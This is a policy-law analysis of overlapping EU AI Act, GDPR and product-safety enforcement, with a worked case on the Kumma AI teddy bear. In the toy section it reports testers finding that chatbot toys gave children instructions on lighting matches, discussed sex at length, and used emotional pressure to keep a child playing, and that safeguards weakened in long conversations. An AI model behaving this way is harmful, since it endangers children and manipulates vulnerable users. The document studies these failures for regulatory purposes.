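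The governments' security argument is strong for reports of cyberattacks, which can describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. It is weaker for AI incidents such as a misread medical note. A national entry point could still serve a bank that answers to three national authorities, but only if the law requires the entry point to accept AI Act reports.

### When one authority applies another's law

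After the reports are filed, the investigations begin to overlap. The bank's financial supervisor may suspect that the scoring tool's use of applicants' letters breaches the GDPR, which the supervisor does not enforce. The leading case on what the supervisor can do is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in July 2023.

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It considered this an abuse of Facebook's market power, partly because it thought the practice broke the GDPR. Meta replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

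The court held that a competition authority may examine whether conduct complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But EU countries and their authorities have a duty of sincere cooperation, which requires the authority to take these steps:

- It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
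- If it is unsure what the ruling means, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and, where appropriate, wait for its decision.
- If nobody is investigating, it must still consult the data protection authority before concluding that the conduct breaks the GDPR.
- If the data protection authority does not object or reply within a reasonable time, it can continue.

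The Bundeskartellamt had consulted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected. The court said this appeared to be enough.

The judgment concerned competition law, but the duty to cooperate comes from the EU treaties, so it should also bind a financial supervisor or a device authority. The supervisor could treat a GDPR breach as evidence that the bank manages its scoring tool badly if it asked the data protection authority first, but it could not fine the bank under the GDPR. The judgment does not define "a reasonable time", which could encourage delay. National authorities could solve this by agreeing, for example, that silence for 30 days means no objection.

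### Joint investigations and slow answers

Article 74(11) of the AI Act provides for joint investigations only by market surveillance authorities, with or without the Commission, and only for high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The GDPR has its own joint operations for data protection authorities. Neither law sets up a joint team of market surveillance and data protection authorities.

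The closest provision is Article 77. If an equality body or data protection authority cannot tell from the documents whether a system has broken fundamental rights law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and the market surveillance authority must involve it closely. This would suit the bank's case, where the data protection authority could choose letters from applicants with different backgrounds and the financial supervisor could have the tool score them. Both would then have the same results, though each would still write its own decision.

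If only the AI Office supervises a system, a national authority that wants the Office to act must name the firm, describe the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the firm has broken and explain why. It may then wait up to four months for an answer. But if the provider reports a serious incident, the European Union's amended AI Act applies the ordinary rule that the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. A national authority that learns of a dangerous fault may therefore get the quickest result by pressing the provider to report it.

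### Evidence that cannot travel

Suppose a very large search engine contains a chatbot built on the faulty model, and the chatbot tells users that they have illnesses their doctors ruled out. Two teams in the Commission could investigate, one under the AI Act and one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the Commission can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the firm agrees.

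Recitals are not binding on their own, but Article 75a(8) of the amended AI Act has a similar effect in one direction. It allows information that the AI Office collects under its new powers to be used only for the purposes of the Act.

Such limits are justified because a firm that answers questions about one suspected breach should not discover later that it has supplied the evidence for another, without a chance to defend itself. But they also create the duplication that the Omnibus was supposed to reduce, since the second team has to ask for the same documents again. Firms will often agree to let the documents be shared to save work, though a firm that expects a large fine has less reason to agree.

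The limit probably does not require officials to ignore what they have read. In 1992, in a case about Spanish banks (C-67/91), the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission investigation as evidence in their own cases, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open one. If the same reasoning applies here, the second team could use the first team's file to decide what information to demand under its own powers.

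The limit may also conflict with market surveillance authorities' duty to exchange information with bodies that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority, so it is unclear which rule prevails when a data protection authority asks it for documents. The Commission should settle this before the first case, because a firm could challenge a fine that rests on evidence the authority was not entitled to use.

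### When a second punishment is lawful

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars double punishment (*ne bis in idem*), and this covers heavy administrative fines as well as criminal ones. The Court of Justice set out the modern test in two judgments on 22 March 2022.

The first, *bpost* (C-117/20), concerned the Belgian postal company bpost. In 2011 the postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million over a system of discounts that it considered discriminatory. The competition authority then fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its market power with the same system, after taking the regulator's fine into account. A court later annulled the regulator's fine because the system did not discriminate.

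The court asked whether there was a final decision on the merits, which can be an acquittal, and whether the second case concerned the same facts. Only the facts matter for this question. It makes no difference that the two laws have different names for the offence or protect different interests. If both answers are yes, the second case is a double prosecution, and it is lawful only if it meets further conditions:

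- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims, so that the cases complement each other.
- Clear and precise rules let the firm foresee that both could apply and that the authorities would coordinate.
- The authorities did coordinate, and the cases were close together in time.
- The penalties, taken together, match the seriousness of the offence.

In *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), the German and Austrian competition authorities both enforced the same EU competition rules. Germany had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for sharing out markets with competitors including Nordzucker. Austria then brought a case against both firms, relying on a phone call about the Austrian market that the German decision also mentioned. The court held that Austria could proceed if the German decision had not covered the cartel's object or effects in Austria. If it had, a second case could not be justified,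 because both authorities had the same aim.

If Germany's authority fined a company that sells scoring software across the EU under the AI Act for harm to applicants in both Germany and Austria, Austria's authority could probably not fine it again for the same harm. Austria's authority would have a stronger case if the German decision covered only applicants in Germany. An authority should therefore state in its decision which countries and people its fine covers.

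*Volkswagen* (C-27/22, September 2023) shows how easily a second punishment can fail. In August 2016 Italy's consumer authority fined Volkswagen €5 million for selling cars with software that cheated emissions tests and for misleading advertising, and Volkswagen appealed. In June 2018 a German prosecutor fined the company €1 billion over the same software, which it accepted and paid. The German decision became final while the Italian appeal was still pending.

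The court held that the German decision could block the Italian fine, even though Italy imposed its fine earlier, because the German decision became final first. The problem was the apparent lack of coordination between the German and Italian authorities, not the total of the fines, since the Italian fine was only 0.5% of the German one. The court left it to the Italian judges to decide whether the facts were identical, since similar facts are not enough to block a fine.

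The case also suggests that a firm facing a small fine from one authority and a large one from another could accept the small one quickly and argue that it blocks the large one. Authorities can prevent this by agreeing early on which facts each fine will cover.

### The fines for a firm with €2 billion in turnover

The AI Act and the GDPR both set the maximum fine for large firms at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentage is always higher.

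| Breach | Law | Ceiling | Maximum at €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practice | AI Act | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Duties for high-risk AI | AI Act | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities | AI Act | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Data protection principles or individuals' rights | GDPR | €20 million or 4% | €80 million |
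| Security, breach notification or impact assessment | GDPR | €10 million or 2% | €40 million |

If the bank had this turnover and broke both its high-risk duties and a GDPR principle, such as accuracy, the maximum fines would total €60 million + €80 million = €140 million. This equals the maximum fine for a prohibited practice alone. If a prohibited practice also broke the GDPR's principles, the maximum would be €140 million + €80 million = €220 million. Authorities would fine the bank far less than these amounts for 12 refused loans.

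The gap between the maximum fines under the AI Act and the GDPR is wider for smaller firms. The Omnibus gives firms slightly above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the AI Act's two ceilings for most breaches. Such a firm with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million for breaking its high-risk duties under the AI Act, but up to €20 million under the GDPR.

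Suppose the data protection authority fines the bank €3 million for keeping inaccurate records about the 12 applicants, and the decision becomes final. The financial supervisor then proposes a €5 million fine under the AI Act because loan officers could not see the applicants' letters. A court would first compare the facts of the two cases. If the supervisor's case is about how the bank had set up the tool since its launch, the court may treat it as a separate matter. If both cases are about the same refusals, the conditions in *bpost* apply.

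The bank would probably lose on foreseeability. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force, so the bank could expect both laws to apply, and Article 77 requires the two authorities to cooperate. Under Article 99(7), authorities should also consider fines the firm has already received under other laws for the same conduct. Italy and Germany had no comparable arrangement for Volkswagen's case.

If both fines punished the unfair treatment of the same applicants, the bank's best argument might be that they have the same purpose. In *bpost*, one law opened up the postal market and the other protected competition, whereas the AI Act and the GDPR both protect fundamental rights. The supervisor could answer this better if its decision concentrated on what the GDPR does not cover, such as the training of loan officers or the tool's test results.

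How the authorities coordinated also matters. Under Recital 32, authorities should take account of fines imposed through a final decision, but two parallel cases may produce two draft fines before either is final. The authorities would then have to show each other their drafts. A court could also ask for proof that they coordinated, so they should keep a record of when they met, who asked for which documents, and how the later authority adjusted its fine.

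### One lead authority or several

Legislators can avoid most double fines by giving each case to one lead authority, as with the AI Office's exclusive powers and the GDPR's one-stop shop. The firm gets one set of questions and one decision. But if the lead authority is slow, short of staff or reluctant to act, no other authority can easily step in. A change of lead can also end a case, as happened with Italy's fine against OpenAI.

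Under a concurrent model, several authorities keep their powers. If the device authority sees only a minor medical risk, the equality body can still act for the patients who use interpreters. The drawbacks are repeated questions and the legal risk seen in Volkswagen's case.

British competition law combines the two models. Sector regulators such as Ofcom, which covers communications, and the Financial Conduct Authority can enforce competition law in their own fields alongside the Competition and Markets Authority. Under regulations from 2014, they must agree which one of them will pursue a case, and the Competition and Markets Authority decides if they cannot. This works partly because they all enforce the same statute. A device authority cannot take over a GDPR case so easily, because it has no power under that law.

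A sensible compromise would be to name a lead authority for each AI incident rather than for each law. The device authority could lead on the patient and the financial supervisor on the applicants, while the AI Office coordinates questions to the developer so that the developer receives a single request for its test results. The other authorities would keep the power to take urgent measures, and could open their own cases if the lead had not started one within a fixed period. If two fines followed, this arrangement would also help the authorities show that they had coordinated.

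### What cooperation forums have achieved

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum shows the limits of voluntary coordination. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection authority) and Ofcom founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021. It has no legal powers, so it cannot allocate a case or make a member share a file.

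The forum has been most useful before anything goes wrong. Its members have published joint research on auditing algorithms, and pairs of them have issued joint statements on how their rules interact, such as those on competition and data protection. In April 2024 the forum opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot funded with more than £2 million of government money. A firm whose product raised questions for two or more members could send one query and get one joint, informal answer. The forum published anonymised versions of its answers so that other firms could use them. For a company like the hospital supplier, this would be cheaper than paying lawyers to predict each regulator's view. But the British medical device regulator and the health and safety regulator are not members, so the forum could not have given a complete answer about the diagnosis software or the robot arm.

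There is less evidence that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum changes enforcement. Early in 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation under online safety law into sexualised images from X's chatbot Grok, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened another under data protection law. Separate investigations may be right, because the regulators were asking different questions, but X still had to respond to both. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum a statutory basis and requiring its members to consult each other, but the government did not do so.

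In 2022, Australia's four digital regulators set up a similar forum, which has published working papers on subjects including large language models. The number of papers and joint statements is a poor measure of how well regulators coordinate on actual cases. A forum could instead publish how often two members asked a firm for the same documents, how long members took to answer each other, and how many cases one member dropped because another was already handling them.

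## Worked example: a talking toy built on a general-purpose model

Kumma is a $99 AI teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy built on general-purpose models. The hospital supplier, the bank and the robot maker are invented, but this product is real. In November 2025 a consumer group reported that the bear gave instructions for lighting a match and talked about sex at length.

### What the testers found

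Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One toy could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in conversations that lasted up to an hour.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but buyers could choose other models on a website. On GPT-4o, the bear told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that a child should ask an adult. On Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match, while warning against playing with matches alone. In short conversations, it tended to say a little about sex or drugs and then change the subject. In longer ones on GPT-4o, when a researcher mentioned a sexual topic, the bear went into detail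 and brought up further explicit topics itself.

Press reports and databases have confused which model did what. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. An authority that relied on it would send its questions about matches to the wrong company. The entry also describes direct harm to children, but the testers were adults and do not report that the bear hurt any child.

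The tests are good evidence of what the bear could say, but not of how often it would say it to a child. Murray and colleagues present the answers as a sample, because the same question can produce different answers. They also accept that a child is unlikely to ask some of their questions. The two other working toys, Curio's Grok and Miko 3, refused far more often. American law was the same for all three, so much of the difference must come from the makers' choices.

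### Who acted, and in what order

Before publication, the testers asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe, and said it offered them tools for detecting harmful content. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use its own chatbot.

The report came out on 13 November 2025, and accounts differ on when OpenAI suspended FoloToy. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* says it happened a day later, but OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), published on 20 November, says "earlier this week". FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun a safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave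 advice on BDSM* (2025). The OECD entry dates the halt in sales to 15 November or earlier, so it is unclear whether FoloToy or OpenAI acted first.

AFP found that the bear was soon back on sale at the old price, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG tested it again in December and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. Combs (2025) reports that, according to PIRG, FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit.

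None of these accounts mentions an order from a public authority. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to several makers of AI toys in December to ask about their safeguards, but their letters were not binding. Bad publicity and OpenAI's contract terms had an effect within days, faster than most regulators could act. But OpenAI could only withdraw its own model, and FoloToy replaced it with another company's.

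### Would the bear be high-risk in the EU?

Suppose a bear like Kumma, running on a model like GPT-4o, goes on sale in the EU in September 2028, a month after the AI Act's high-risk duties start for toys. FoloToy gives no age range for Kumma, but toy law would still apply if a parent could reasonably assume that the bear is for children under 14 to play with.

Computer games and similar software are not toys under the EU's 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which will still apply in 2028. The bear's software is therefore unlikely to be high-risk as a toy, but it could be high-risk as a safety component. FoloToy did not design it to prevent accidents, so it would be a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Telling a four-year-old how to strike a match seems to meet that test. Explicit conversation is harder to classify, because it meets the test only if "health" includes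 mental health.

A separate AI filter that blocked dangerous answers would clearly be a safety component, since its purpose is to reduce risk. So a maker who installed one would have a weaker case for avoiding the high-risk rules than a maker who did not. The European Commission could remove this perverse incentive by confirming in its guidelines that an unfiltered chatbot in a young child's toy is also a safety component.

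For its AI to count as high-risk, the toy must also need an outside check. Toy makers can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Those standards deal with hazards such as small parts, flames and chemicals, not with conversation. A maker who lists dangerous advice among the bear's hazards therefore needs an outside examination, but one who leaves it off might claim that the standards cover everything. The preamble to the new toy law discourages this by saying that the choice to rely on standards should not affect whether a toy's AI is high-risk.

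The bear's Wi-Fi connection does not settle the question either. Radio equipment law can also require an outside check, but Article 6(1c), which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, excludes checks that concern only risks such as radio interference.

The bear is probably high-risk under the AI Act, in which case FoloToy could use Article 25 to get technical help from the model's developer. If it is not, the Act would require little more than making clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

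### Mental health and the new toy law

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), replaces the 2009 directive on 1 August 2030, two years after the AI Act's duties for toys begin. It sets no particular requirements for hazards that come from AI, which its preamble leaves to the AI Act. If the bear is not high-risk under the AI Act, neither law therefore covers most of the hazards from its AI.

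That leaves the general rule that a toy must not endanger children's health or safety when used as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. The 2009 directive has a similar rule. The general rule lets an authority act against a toy that meets every specific standard, and it is probably the best legal basis for acting against a toy bear that explains how to light matches.

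Mental health appears only in the preamble, which says that a maker's safety assessment should cover the health risks of digitally connected toys, including any risk to mental health, where appropriate. The article on safety assessments lists chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. It also requires makers of AI toys to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities, but does not mention psychological harm. A maker who ignored mental health would break no express rule, although an authority could cite the preamble when deciding what "health" means.

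A toy can raise concerns even when it avoids explicit topics. When a researcher asked the Miko 3 robot how it would feel if he left, it answered that it would feel "very sad". It also gave daily rewards for playing with it. Neither behavior causes the kind of injury that toy inspectors are used to. Parents and psychologists have reason to worry, but an inspector who wanted to ban the toy would have to prove a risk without any long-term studies to draw on.

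### Who could act in Europe

The national toy authority could order FoloToy to correct, withdraw or recall the bear. It can also give orders to importers, retailers and warehouses, which is important because the toy ships from China. It cannot give orders to the model's developer. If the bear is high-risk under the AI Act, the same authority normally enforces that law too, since the AI Office's exclusive authority does not cover toys.

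The data protection authority would have an easier case. FoloToy did not ask for a parent's consent before the testers started talking to the bear, and the testers could find no explanation of what the company did with children's voices. The bear's wireless hotspot was also insecure. If FoloToy had no base in the EU, every member state's authority could act.

The AI Office supervises the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and the worst exchanges with Kumma happened in long conversations. A developer that knows about such a limitation should mention it in its documents for customers. The AI Office also has a stronger case for treating this fault as a systemic risk than it has for dropped negations, because weakened safeguards could affect children in many products at once.

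If a child burned a hand after following the bear's advice, the maker would have to report the accident under product safety law and, if the AI is high-risk, also under the AI Act. The AI Act spares medical device makers from reporting injuries twice, but that exception does not cover toys.

### The United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees toys. Makers must have an outside laboratory test children's products, and toys must meet more than 100 tests and standards for hazards such as lead, sharp edges and choking. None of them covers conversation. If the bear's advice creates a substantial risk of injury, the CPSC could seek a recall. Murray and colleagues point out that nearly all recalls are voluntary, because the agency cannot automatically order one. The agency would also struggle to treat explicit conversation as a physical injury.

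The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use two laws. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, so the missing consent step is a fairly straightforward case. In 2025 the FTC accused Apitor, which makes programmable robots, of collecting thousands of children's locations without proper consent. Under the second law, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a maker advertised a toy as safe for children without testing what the toy said. It can also use this power against model developers, but only for an unfair or deceptive practice. In September 2025 the agency ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect young people, but that inquiry gathers information and does not change any product.

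California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, adds some protection. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to take precautions with users they know to be minors, and it lets injured people sue. The law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Kumma did not seem to use the information testers entered about a child, so FoloToy could argue that its bear does not qualify. As passed, the law mainly targets sexual images and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so the bear's explanations of sexual practices might not break it, and its advice about matches would not. Lawmakers have proposed tougher measures, including a California bill from January 2026 that would ban toys with companion chatbots for four years.

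### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act would mainly require FoloToy to tell users that the bear uses generative AI. The Act's "high-impact" category covers fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, but not toys. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4o between the EU's threshold and South Korea's higher one, so only the EU would impose extra safety duties on its developer.

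The sector authorities would handle most of the regulation. A designated laboratory must test toys before sale, and the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards can order a recall. The Personal Information Protection Commission can act if a company collects data from a child under 14 without a guardian's consent. As in the United States, the laboratory tests do not cover what the toy says.

### Counting the checks on one bear

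The table applies the three systems to the same bear in September 2028, assuming their present laws and timetables remain unchanged. It counts all the statutes on one subject as a single law. The subjects are product safety, radio equipment, cybersecurity, personal data, consumer protection and AI, with California as the example for the states. South Korea has one law fewer because its security certification for connected devices is voluntary.

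| | EU | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws engaged | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Authorities with power to act | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside checks before sale | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks that cover what the bear says | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties to report faults or incidents | Up to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Authorities that can order a change to the model | 2 (AI Office, data protection authority) | 1 (FTC) | 1 (data protection authority) |

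The EU's authorities are those for toys, for radio equipment and cybersecurity, for data protection and for consumer protection, plus the AI Office. Some member states would split or merge these jobs. In the US, they are the CPSC, the FTC, the radio regulator and California's attorney general. In South Korea, they are the toy and data authorities, the fair trade commission and the science ministry, which handles both radio equipment and AI. The EU's figure for outside checks is a range because makers who follow harmonised standards for toys and cybersecurity can choose whether to use an outside check.

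The three systems have similar numbers of laws covering the bear. They differ more in whether anyone must examine its conversation before a child hears it. Only the EU might require this, starting in August 2028 and only if the bear is classed as high-risk. The EU also has far more reporting duties, but most would not have applied to Kumma, because nobody was hurt and no hacker was involved.

In every column, an authority can order a change to the model only if the developer has broken a particular law, for example by misusing personal data, and not merely because a toy gave dangerous advice.

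Kumma reached customers even though no required test covered its conversation, which is enough to prove that a gap exists. This one case cannot show how common such toys are. Nor can it show whether the EU's rules would have stopped Kumma, because the most relevant ones did not yet apply. Kumma is also an extreme case, so it is useful for finding weak points in the law but a poor guide to the average toy. A country that designed its whole system around it might focus too much on toys that already refuse to talk about sex, and too little on those that discourage children from leaving.

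### A silent update after sale

Now suppose that in January 2029 the developer replaces the model under the same name without telling FoloToy. The new version is friendlier and refuses requests less often in long conversations. Ten thousand bears already in children's homes switch to it on the same night, with no change to their boxes, certificates or instructions.

In the EU, the update could change which law applies. According to the preamble to the EU's July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's exemption for older systems covers later units of the same type and model. One lawful sale before 2 August 2028 would therefore exempt all later bears until the design changed significantly. A new AI model could well count as a significant change, and FoloToy would then lose its exemption immediately without knowing it. If authorities decide that it doesn't count, the company could sell the bear for years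 with an AI model that nobody had assessed under the Act.

The new Toy Safety Regulation deals with digital changes directly, but only from August 2030. A change to a toy after sale is "substantial" if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A company that makes such a change becomes the toy's legal manufacturer only if it also supplies the toy. The model's developer supplies only the model, so FoloToy would remain responsible for a change it did not make. It would have to keep the toy safe for as long as children can be expected to use it, and update its safety assessment when it gets relevant information.

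The word "planned" leaves a loophole, because FoloToy could write in its technical file that the model will change from time to time and then argue that no update is substantial. An assessor should accept such a plan only if it specifies the tests that each new version must pass, as the FDA's change control plans do for medical software. Similarly, FoloToy foresaw that buyers would switch between the models Kumma offered, so it should have tested the bear with each one.

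American toy makers must repeat their laboratory tests after a material change that could affect compliance with a safety rule. No safety rule covers a toy's conversation, so changing the AI model would not trigger a test. The CPSC and the FTC could act once somebody complained, and South Korea's authorities could do much the same.

Complaints may take a long time to arrive when parents have no record of what a toy said and depend on what a small child repeats. FoloToy gave parents no such record for Kumma. Curio gives parents transcripts and keeps them for 90 days, so a parent could notice a change within days.

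Testing would be more reliable, but it takes more work than a single inspection. Suppose the updated bear gives dangerous advice in one of every 50 long conversations. A tester would have only a 33% chance of hearing it in 20 conversations. A 95% chance would take 149 conversations, or about 25 hours at ten minutes each. A toy company could automate most of this by sending typed questions to the model and reviewing the answers, and could repeat the test whenever the model changed. Retesting would require the developer to announce each update and keep the old version available until the test is finished. FoloToy can ask for both in its contract, but a small toy company has little bargaining power, and Article 25 would help only if the bear's AI is high-risk.
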